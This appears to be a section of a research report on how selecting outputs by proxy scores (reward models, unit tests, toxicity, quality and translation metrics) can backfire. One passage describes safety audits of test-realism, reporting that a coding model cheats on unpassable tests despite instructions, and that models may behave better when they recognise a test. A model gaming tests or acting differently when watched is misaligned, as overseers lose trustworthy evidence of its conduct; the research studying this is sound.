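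When the verifier selected from 100 solutions per problem, a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy kept improving up to 400 solutions, or about 5 nats, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that beyond this point, the risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly outweighs the benefit of a wider search. They settled on 100, which gave most of the gain with modest compute.

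Letting several high-scoring solutions vote on the final answer improved accuracy further. It worked best to let the top three to five vote when there were 100 solutions, and about the top 30 when there were 3,200. Voting probably helps because correct solutions all reach the same number, while a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly wins only if other high-scoring solutions reach the same wrong number. The shop could not apply voting directly to its emails, because two good replies to a customer rarely match word for word.

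### Code that passes weak tests

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected result. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied pipelines that generate programs until one passes such tests, which act as a threshold filter on one candidate at a time. They used the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the filter, and measured true quality with the much more thorough tests of the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones is a false positive. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

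More attempts cannot make a passing program more likely to be right. If a fifth of the programs that pass for a task are wrong, the pipeline will return a wrong program a fifth of the time. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more false positives. For several of them, the share of passing programs that were right was lower than the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, so no amount of resampling could raise them to that accuracy.

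Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a reward of 1 and a false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and scored a task as 0 if no program passed within K attempts. With no penalty, more attempts never made the result worse. With a penalty of 4, the best K was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all.

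This decline comes from a change in the mix of tasks. Models solve the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard ones, where false positives are more common. On any one task, the first program to pass is just as likely to be right on the fiftieth attempt as on the first. The decline in best-of-N has a different cause, because a larger N finds candidates with higher scores, whereas a program here can only pass or fail.

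In an invented example, half the tasks are easy, and each attempt at an easy task has a 50% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being a false positive. On the hard half, these chances are 1% and 5%. If the reward is 1 for a correct program and −4 for a false positive, the average reward per task is 0.135 with one attempt, 0.158 with two, 0.130 with three and −0.28 with ten. The share of returned programs that are wrong rises from 11% with one attempt to 28% with ten.

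False positives rose steeply with K for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. The best K for those models was much higher when false positives did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Measurements from 2026

Gui and colleagues later examined how common such declines are among released reward models, using a public collection of answers from 2024. The collection contains 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models, on five sets of tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions and short Python programs (MBPP+). Thirteen reward models had scored the answers, which gives 65 pairs of task set and reward model.

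For each pair, Gui and colleagues compared the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 with the average answer to the same prompt. In 59 pairs the top four were right at least as often as the average. In the other six, all on MBPP+, they were right less often.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | How often it ranks a right program above a wrong one | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
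| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |

Only Eurus shows a rise in quality followed by a statistically clear fall. Using Starling, either InternLM2 model or Nemotron to choose among two or more programs gives worse code than taking the first program the generator wrote. The evidence is weaker for Skywork and the smaller InternLM2 model, whose losses may be partly due to chance.

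These failures are much easier to find than the one in the 30/69/1 example, where the classifier ranked 98.6% of pairs correctly. Four of the six reward models rank a wrong program above a right one more than half the time, and the other two are close to chance. An ordinary test of ranking accuracy would have exposed all six. Gui and colleagues find that ranking accuracy predicts which pairs are at risk about as well as their measure of the top scores. In their theory, a reward model that ranks most pairs well can still fail among the highest-scoring answers, but these pools contain no clear case of this.

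The wrong programs ranked near the top look polished. They are about 13% longer than other wrong programs, more often contain a written description of the function, and are more likely to be valid Python, but they less often include examples or checks. Whether choosing by score improves accuracy also depends on which model generated the programs. The top four choices by the reward model Eurus were right 13.0 percentage points more often than average for programs by Llama 3 8B, but 12.7 points less often for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models also raised accuracy for some generators and lowered it for others.

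Gui and colleagues tested larger batches in a separate experiment. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model generated 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, and four open reward models scored them. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, as is usual, no curve had a statistically supported fall, and the largest measured drop was 0.7 percentage points.

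Gui and colleagues also scored the answers without the questions. On MATH-500, this moved the peak for one reward model, Tulu 3 8B, from N = 64 to N = 4, and by N = 256 accuracy had fallen by 6.0 points. When they put "[Question omitted]" where the question had been, Tulu again had no supported fall and peaked at N = 96, so removing the question was not enough to cause the failure. In the failing version, the answer sat where the user's message normally goes, and this unfamiliar layout may have caused the failure. Another reward model, Skywork Qwen3 4B, was still improving at N = 256 in both versions without the question.

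*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) also found large falls in accuracy on tasks other than code. The generator was Llama 3.2 3B, and the main reward model was a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512. BigBench-Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

| Task | Accuracy at the best N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
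| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Many BigBench-Hard tasks are multiple choice, and blind guessing would score well above 1.7%, so most of the top-scoring replies at N = 512 probably contained no usable answer, rather than a poor attempt at reasoning. Picking the best N after seeing the results always exaggerates the later fall a little, because some values of N will have scored well by luck. But the repeated runs by Yu and colleagues varied by only about one percentage point, too little to account for these drops.

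### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in how hard they select, what does the scoring and how they measure true quality.

| Study | Scorer | True quality | Largest N | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward models, 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Gold model | 60,000 | 10.0 |
| Cobbe and colleagues | Verifier, 6 billion parameters | Correct final answer | 3,200 | 7.1 |
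| Stroebl and colleagues | Unit tests | More thorough tests | 200 attempts | (pass or fail) |
| Gui and colleagues, public collection | 13 released reward models | Checked answers and programs | 32 | 2.5 |
| Gui and colleagues, maths | 4 released reward models | Correct final answer | 256 | 4.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | OpenAssistant reward model | Correct final answer | 512 | 5.2 |

Selection strength explains part of the disagreement. A decline like the one Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 solutions would not show up in a collection with 32 answers per prompt. Some of the 59 pairs without a bad top eighth might fail with 1,000 answers per prompt.

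It cannot explain everything, because Gui and colleagues found no supported fall on GSM8K at N = 256, while Yu and colleagues found one of nearly eight points at N = 512, only 0.7 nats further on. The OpenAssistant model is older than the reward models Gui and colleagues used, which probably contributed. But Yu and colleagues also tried two newer Skywork reward models on GSM8K and report the same rise and fall. Gui and colleagues tested one of these, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the same benchmark and found a drop of only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. With the scorer and the benchmark the same, the main remaining differences are the generator and the larger N. A 3-billion-parameter generator may write more wrong solutions, or stranger ones, than a 7-billion-parameter model from another family. That would fit the results for Eurus, which was useful for one generator's programs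 and harmful for another's.

Making a reward model larger does little by itself to prevent over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies held up better within one family trained on the same comparisons, but this pattern does not hold across families. Selecting with Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, worsens results on MBPP+ at N = 2, while results on MATH-500 are still improving at N = 256 with a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model. Reward models learn mostly from people's preferences between replies, so they may score a polished program highly even if it has a subtle bug. A scorer's ability to identify correct answers in the task at hand seems to matter more than its parameter count.

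The size of the fall also depends on whether an experiment measures quality with a gold model or checked answers. A gold model is likely to share some of the proxy's mistakes, since both are reward models built on GPT-3, and so to give high scores to replies that a careful reader would reject. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility, which would make their curves too optimistic. Checked answers avoid this problem, but they test only the final result, so a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning passes as good. They also limit the evidence to mathematics, code and similar tasks. For open-ended writing such as the shop's replies, the longest measured curves still come from the 2022 gold-model experiment. Even the experiments published in 2026 used generators released in 2024, so they do not show where the peak lies for current models.

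## What toxicity, quality and realism classifiers select for in text

Open-ended text has no single correct answer to check against, so researchers have to work out what a classifier rewards by examining what it keeps and discards. The intended quality may keep improving while something nobody scored gets worse, so the damage they find often looks different from the rise and fall of a best-of-N curve.

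### Toxicity filters

Developers use toxicity classifiers to stop language models from producing insults, threats and hate speech. The filter keeps the text that scores lowest for toxicity. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments. It estimates the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion.

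*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) used Perspective to evaluate several ways of detoxifying a model with 1.4 billion parameters. One method filtered the training data by removing web pages that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the pages. Another filtered the model's output with a separate toxicity classifier. It drew up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5 on Perspective.

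| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% |

Human raters then judged 300 continuations for each method. Their average toxicity ratings fell along with the average scores, so the methods did make the text less toxic. But among continuations that still scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the detoxification got stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these high-scoring continuations were false positives.

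This can happen without any change in the classifier. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's output is toxic, 82% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification cuts toxic output to 0.5%, only 17% of the flagged texts are toxic. A developer who then tries to lower the score further is mostly removing harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

Much of that text was about minorities. Under the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues could not tell whether reducing the score further would make the output less toxic to human readers. Their results do not meet the strict definition of over-optimisation, because human ratings of toxicity never rose, but the filtering did limit what the model could write about.

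They measured this effect with the model's loss on existing text, which is the average negative log probability, in nats, that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word). A higher loss means worse prediction. The original model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised both losses, but the loss for female actors rose more. Among ethnic groups, the original model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and the loss on this text rose most after filtering. The loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, which the original model already predicted better.

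The strictest filter also removed 78% of the training pages, so having less data might explain some of the increase in loss. However, Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting, and the loss rose by 7% on the pages least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. A shortage of text alone would probably have raised the loss more evenly.

Loss is much less useful for detecting bias in an output filter. Suppose a filter rejects 99 of every 100 texts that mention an actress and accepts everything else. This makes those texts at most 100 times less likely, which adds at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the total loss on each. Over 100 tokens, that is 0.046 nats per token, which is easy to miss beside a loss of 3.4. Welbl and colleagues prove more generally that if a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most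 −(log ε)/n. Their output filter raised the loss by 0.09 to 0.13 for every group, but such small, similar increases do not show that it treated the groups alike.

Human readers can notice problems that a language model's loss doesn't measure. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2, including a filter that returned the least toxic of ten continuations. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in white-aligned English. Crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. They judged the continuations from all four methods less toxic, but quality was consistently lower for the African-American English prompts than for the white-aligned ones. The gap was largest for staying on topic, because the detoxified models tended to change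 the subject.

Stronger detoxification made the disparity worse. One of the methods, GeDi, steers the model with a second, smaller model, and its strength is adjustable. Xu and colleagues measured its effect with perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on white-aligned English at zero strength, and almost 400 times as high at the highest strengths. The gap in loss grew from about 1.1 to 6 nats per token.

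Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments are also attacks on minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often among the toxic examples. A classifier trained on these comments learns to associate the dialect and the words with toxicity, so a pipeline that keeps text with low toxicity scores tends to discard text containing either.

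These experiments used models and classifiers from 2021, so they cannot show whether newer classifiers make the same mistakes. Jigsaw's training data is still in use, however. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes classifiers trained on it among the tools for measuring detoxification, and treats human judgement as the check on automatic scores.

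### What quality filters prefer

Developers also use classifiers to choose a language model's training text. The candidates are then web pages instead of a generator's outputs. A page's true quality is harder to define than a single reply's, because a page matters only for what it contributes to the trained model.

A common kind of quality classifier learns to tell a small set of trusted text, such as Wikipedia articles or good answers to questions, from ordinary web pages. The filter keeps the pages that look most like the trusted set. At least, that is the usual description. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*, show why it is misleading. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of trusted and ordinary pages and learns perfectly, its score for page x is

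s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x)),

where the two p's are the probabilities of the page in the trusted set and on the web. The score depends only on the ratio between them. Suppose encyclopaedia-style articles make up 20% of the trusted set and 10% of the web, while worked exam solutions make up 1% of the trusted set and 0.01% of the web. The articles score 0.67 and the solutions 0.99. A strict filter therefore keeps the solutions and drops the articles, although articles are 20 times as common in the trusted set. It prefers pages that are unlike the rest of the web.

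Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring shares of a web collection. As the filter tightened, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. But for every trusted set except ARC-Easy's own questions, the loss on that set fell at first and then rose again. For two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

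They found the reason by scoring the trusted text with the classifier and dividing it into ten equal groups by score. As the filter tightened, the loss on the highest-scoring group fell steadily, while the loss on the lowest-scoring group rose sharply. The filter had in effect also selected part of the trusted set, which happened to be closer to the benchmark questions.

This counts as over-optimisation if the designers want a model that predicts the trusted text well, in which case they should have stopped earlier. For a model meant to answer science questions, true quality mostly kept rising.

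Other quality classifiers are trained on a language model's ratings. The makers of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training collection, had a Llama model rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this classifier and two similar ones by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a pass mark of 3, the classifiers accepted 5% to just over 7% of the rewritten pages whose originals had scored 2 or less.

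This looks like causal Goodhart, since an encyclopaedic style correlates with educational content on the web but does not cause it. The experiment leaves some doubt, because a rewritten page may be clearer and so teach a little more, and the rewriting model may not have followed its instructions exactly.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked people to rate 100 pages by the same criteria as the language model. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's, so part of the error was already in the labels the classifier learned from. That gap does not apply to the web as a whole, because they chose pages whose scores changed most when rewritten.

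The FineWeb-Edu classifier also scores some subjects higher than others, and science is among the highest-scoring of 26 domains. A developer who used it to filter training data for a model in a low-scoring domain would lose much of the relevant text. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work in which quality classifiers removed good text in dialect and colloquial language.

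A quality filter can make the benchmarks that developers use to check it less reliable. Web collections contain leaked benchmark questions, sometimes with their answers. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English language models, found that neural quality filters tend to give such text very high scores. If a filter keeps 2% of a web collection but all of its leaked questions, those questions' share of the training data grows fiftyfold. A model can then do better on the benchmark because it has seen more of the answers. This could explain some of the benchmark gains in studies of quality filtering, though the finding does not establish how much.

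Godey and colleagues trained their own classifier to select for clear, accurate and well-organised writing instead of educational value. Models trained on its selections scored below most models of similar size on benchmarks, but a language model judging writing samples in both languages tended to prefer theirs to the competitors'. The judge is another proxy, so this does not prove that the writing was better, but it does suggest that benchmark accuracy is an incomplete measure of what a filter achieves. When the team deliberately continued training on benchmark test questions, the scores became competitive and the writing got moderately worse.

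### Bad selection or too little data

Stricter filtering changes which pages remain and also how many. To separate the two effects, one can compare the filtered set with a random sample of the same size. For any measure of model quality M,

M(filtered) − M(all) = [M(filtered) − M(random sample)] + [M(random sample) − M(all)].

The first bracket is the effect of which text the classifier selects, and the second is the effect of having less text. Over-optimisation concerns the first. The second would arise even with a perfect classifier, which would eventually leave too little text to train on.

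In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao kept the amount of text fixed and used a classifier that distinguished ordinary web pages from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. He followed GPT-3's filtering method, which gives even low-scoring pages some chance of being kept. The filter keeps a page with score s with probability (2 − s)^−α, so a higher α makes it stricter. At α = 8, it keeps about 0.4% of pages that score 0, 4% of pages that score 0.5 and 47% of pages that score 0.9.

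Gao used six settings of α, which discarded between 41% and 93% of pages. For each, he processed enough of the web to get 40 gigabytes of text, then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested it on 13 tasks. Average accuracy rose with moderate filtering and fell with stricter filtering. Several tasks had no clear trend, either because the models scored near chance or because the results were noisy. On most of the others, accuracy rose and then fell, and a looser filter beat the strictest one on almost every task. Since every model had the same amount of text, the decline must come from which pages the classifier chose.

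The decline also began at fairly weak selection. Even Gao's strictest setting moved the distribution of pages by at most 2.7 nats, whereas accuracy in Cobbe and colleagues' maths experiment began to fall at about 5 nats. GPT-3's developers discarded about 98.7% of their pages, well beyond the range Gao tested.

Gao attributed the decline to regressional Goodhart, but random error that is independent of quality would normally only slow the improvement. His follow-up test suggests a more systematic error. He trained another classifier to recognise text that resembled books and measured how much of it each filtered set contained. The share stayed about constant until the filter discarded 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of passages from novels, fell when the filter discarded about 80%. Text resembling medical abstracts also disappeared,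 shortly before the main fall in accuracy on a task based on such abstracts.

The classifier had therefore learned to recognise the kind of page that Reddit users share, which excludes a lot of good writing. Scoring each page on its own can also produce a poor collection even if every score is right, because a model may learn less from a thousand excellent pages on the same subject than from a thousand more varied pages of slightly lower quality. This problem does not arise when a pipeline selects a single reply.

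Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, report more favourable results. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of two large collections, then fine-tuned and tested them on tasks that included 30 question-answering datasets. Quality filtering mostly improved performance on these tasks, even though it left less text to train on. The first bracket must have been positive and large enough to outweigh any loss in the second.

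This is compatible with Gao's results, because he also saw an improvement at first. Longpre and colleagues started with collections that had already been through basic cleaning, and they used fairly lenient thresholds. Their classifier scored each page from 0 to 1, with 1 the worst, and the strictest of their four quality filters kept everything up to 0.7. They mostly tested removing very bad pages, whereas Gao's stricter settings also removed many ordinary ones.

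Models trained on text that passed even a lenient quality filter produced more toxic output. Pages with high toxicity scores tended to have higher quality scores than pages with low toxicity scores. Books contained high-quality text but were also the most toxic source. Toxicity filters made output less toxic but worsened performance on other tasks. When a developer uses both filters, each partly offsets the other's benefit.

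Nait Saada and colleagues also ruled out a shortage of data, since each of their filtered sets was large enough to train a model without repeating text. Unlike Gao, they found that stricter filtering usually kept improving benchmark accuracy. The benchmarks may explain much of the difference. Most of their experiments used ARC-Easy, a set of science questions that resemble several of their trusted sets, while Gao averaged over 13 tasks, some of which depended on text that his filter removed. Their one clear exception supports this explanation, because accuracy on ARC-Easy dipped under very strict filtering when the trusted set was mathematical web pages, probably because the remaining pages were too specialised.

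Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) conclude in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version, even though two of the three test collections were filtered web text. Small models still benefited from filtering. With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to match four of the five filtered versions.

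Mohri and colleagues measured the sum of the two brackets, and the second was probably very large. The strictest filter left about 14 million tokens. Training a model on 10 billion tokens would mean repeating each of them about 700 times, and the model gains less from each repetition. Four of the five filters selected English text, removed repetitive pages or applied similar rules, and did not use a classifier to score quality. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that discarding text does more harm when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce, but weak evidence that classifiers choose the wrong pages.

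It does give a reason to think bad pages harm large models less than developers assume. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order to the training data, small models got worse. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the scrambled documents than without them, except when they outnumbered the ordinary text by eight to one. The researchers expected the model to catch up even in that case with more training. False statements may be more harmful than nonsense, since a model trained on enough repetitions of the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will presumably learn it. In a brief check of four subjects, the researchers found far more pages that supported the correct answers to exam questions than contradicted them.

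Few developers today have enough compute to follow the advice to use no filter. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the full 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection, training on the unfiltered text would start to give better models than training on one common filtered version at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest training runs.

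| Study | Text left after stricter filtering | Effect of stricter filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | Always 40 gigabytes | Average accuracy rises, then falls |
| Longpre and colleagues | Less | Accuracy mostly rises, and so does toxic output |
| Nait Saada and colleagues | Less, but enough to avoid repetition | Science accuracy mostly rises, while loss on most trusted sets falls, then rises |
| Mohri and colleagues | Less, with heavy repetition | Helps small models and eventually harms large ones |

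Gao's experiment is the clearest evidence that a quality classifier can be over-optimised, because it held the amount of text constant and used a wide range of tasks. But it tested only one simple classifier, on models that are small by current standards, so the point at which accuracy began to fall may not apply to current filters.

### Realism of test scenarios

Safety researchers use language models to generate scenarios that test how other models behave. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, has an auditor model play the user and simulate the environment while a target model works on a task. If the target recognises that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use, so researchers want the scenarios to look real.

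*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures the realism of coding audits with a "realism win rate". A language model compares two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test, so tests that were indistinguishable from real use would average 50%.

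Kissane and colleagues' main experiment used five scenarios to see whether a coding assistant would cheat when asked to fix a bug. Each scenario included a test that no honest fix could pass, and the assistant had instructions not to change the tests. Petri ran each scenario ten times, and a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the transcripts with real coding sessions. The ordinary auditor, which had to invent its own instructions, tools and code, achieved a win rate of 4.6%. The rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to work from.

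They also tried a realism filter, in which a separate classifier blocked the auditor's unrealistic actions and sent them back for rewriting. Real materials gave a higher win rate than this filter. The comparison, if anything, favoured the filter, because the classifier and the final judge both used Sonnet 4.5 and probably shared many preferences. A filter can only choose among what the auditor can write, so if every invented codebase is suspiciously tidy, rejecting the worst ones still leaves a tidy codebase. With real materials, the judge cited "too clean" much less often as a reason for spotting the test, though it cited inconsistent results from the simulated tools slightly more often.

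Better materials did not help in every test. In a scenario where the target learned that it was about to be shut down, the win rate stayed near zero even with real resources. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding resources raised it only to 19.3%. Examples of real user messages also helped little in tests of whether a model flatters its users.

The judge's bias explains part of this. When Kissane and colleagues had it compare pairs of real transcripts, it tended to pick harmful requests as tests and ordinary coding sessions as real. A strict filter on its score would tend to keep harmless, routine scenarios and discard the dangerous ones that safety researchers most need. The bias was weaker when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, so a second judge from another developer might catch some of the errors.

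Another approach was to have the auditor go back and rewrite its message whenever the target said it suspected a test. This reduced such remarks in the final transcripts, but Kissane and colleagues abandoned it. Selecting on what the target says doesn't filter out cases where the target recognises the test but doesn't say so.

The study did not test for over-optimisation. Its experiments varied the auditor's materials and the models involved, but did not select increasingly hard on the win rate while checking realism in another way. Real materials also helped on two further measures, a realism rating from 0 to 10 and a count of transcripts in which the target mentioned being tested. However, Sonnet 4.5 judged these as well as the win rate, so neither was an independent check. The target's behaviour was another kind of check, but Sonnet 4.5, as the target, cheated about as often in the more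 realistic scenarios as in the others. Realism may have made no difference to its behaviour, or the scenarios may still not have been realistic enough.

Kissane and colleagues found the win rate their most useful measure for making repeated improvements, so developers are likely to optimise for it. One advantage it has over most proxy scores is a natural limit of 50%. If generated tests beat comparable real transcripts much more than half the time, the auditor would be producing text with the features that the judge associates with real use, and further increases would no longer mean greater realism.

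## The same failure in translation, images and molecular design

In the study of test realism, the same language model produced both the score and most of the checks on it. Machine translation research shows how misleading such checks can be, because a bilingual reader can compare a translation with its source.

Translation developers estimate quality with automatic metrics. Older metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or letter sequences that a translation shares with a human translation. Newer ones, such as COMET, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and their scores agree better with human judgement. Developers also use metrics to choose among translations. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a system generates N candidates, uses the metric to compare each one with the others as if those were human translations, and returns the candidate with the highest average score.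 This is a form of best-of-N in which each candidate's proxy score depends on the other candidates.

### Wrong numbers and names in translations

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022), Amrhein and Sennrich used this procedure to look for weaknesses in COMET. They trained two models to translate between German and English, generated 100 candidates for each of about 2,000 sentences, and examined the translations COMET selected. Several had a wrong number or name, although most candidates for the same sentence had it right. For example, one selected translation from German gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left his band.

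To find out how common this was, they had a program compare the numbers in each source and translation, then checked the mismatches by hand.

| Metric used for selection | Share of numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

The worst of the four metrics was trained on detailed error annotations and the 2020 version of COMET on overall ratings, so more detailed labels did not prevent the problem. Translations selected with COMET also got people's names wrong more often than those selected with the older metrics.

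Amrhein and Sennrich then took correct translations and changed one item at a time. The average COMET score fell by 0.037 when they changed a number, 0.068 when they changed a name and 0.232 when they changed an ordinary noun. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore get the highest score if it is otherwise slightly better. Numbers and names still had less effect than nouns when the altered translations were compared with human ones instead of the model's candidates, so rough candidates were not the whole cause. Part of the explanation may be that one wrong letter makes a noun look like a mistake, while a number with one wrong digit still looks normal.

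They tried to repair COMET by adding about 61,000 training examples with deliberately wrong numbers or names and lower ratings. This reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. On a standard test of agreement with human ratings, however, the repaired versions differed from the original by no more than 0.006 on average. A developer who relied on that test could not have told which version was worse at detecting wrong numbers and names.

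The experiment used only one batch size, so it does not show whether errors increase with N. Beam search, the usual way to search for the most probable translation, got more numbers right than any of the selection methods, but its candidates are also better than random samples.

### Why a second metric may not be a fair judge

A common precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this against human ratings in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 128 candidate translations of each passage, and they selected among these with many metrics. Human raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes one translation by always taking the most probable next token.

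Selecting translations with a single metric generally did no better than this baseline. In four cases, raters found the selected translations significantly worse, although the same translations scored significantly better on other neural metrics.

One of the four used MetricX-QE, which scores a translation without a reference, so selecting with it is ordinary best-of-128. The table shows the result's scores on various metrics, averaged over 14 language pairs.

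| Metric used for evaluation | Greedy | Selected with MetricX-QE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 | Better |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 | Better |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 | Better |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 | Better |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.4 | Worse |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 | Worse |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 | Worse |

Human raters thought the selected translations were worse, although XCOMET-XXL scored them higher. Their chrF scores were lower, but chrF falls under selection with almost any neural metric, even when people see no difference.

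Selecting translations with a single metric often made them more fluent but less accurate. In Chinese user reviews, selection with MetricX reduced the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one passage, a customer asks whether a parcel has gone out and the seller answers "not yet". In the selected translation, the seller says the item is out of stock. MetricX scored this well above the greedy translation, which was correct.

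Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected with a metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older systems wrote clumsily, so selection could make their translations much more fluent. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, which leaves less benefit to offset the loss of accuracy. The researchers also checked whether unfamiliar kinds of text explained the result and found no clear pattern. A greedy translation is probably better than a random sample, so selection may have improved on the average candidate and still failed to beat the greedy baseline.

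Selecting candidates by their average rank across many metrics worked better. The best combination of metrics significantly outperformed greedy decoding in the human ratings. Different metrics probably overrate different bad translations, so fewer bad translations rank highly on every metric.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the underlying problem metric interference. An evaluation metric is a fair judge of selected output only if its errors are unrelated to those of the metric that did the selecting. In the winner's-curse example, best-of-100 raised the score by 3.55 units and true quality by 1.77. Suppose a second metric has normally distributed errors of the same size, and they have a correlation of ρ with the errors of the first. Under the same selection, the second metric rises by

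1.77 × (1 + ρ).

If the errors are independent, the second metric gives the real gain. At ρ = 0.5 it gives 2.66 units, an overstatement of half.

Developers can't infer ρ from the ordinary correlation between two metrics. Pombal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations. In this model, a pair of metrics with a ρ of 0.5, which would mislead a developer, would produce exactly that figure. So would a pair with completely independent errors, which would not mislead a developer, if the variance in quality were three times the variance of each metric's error.

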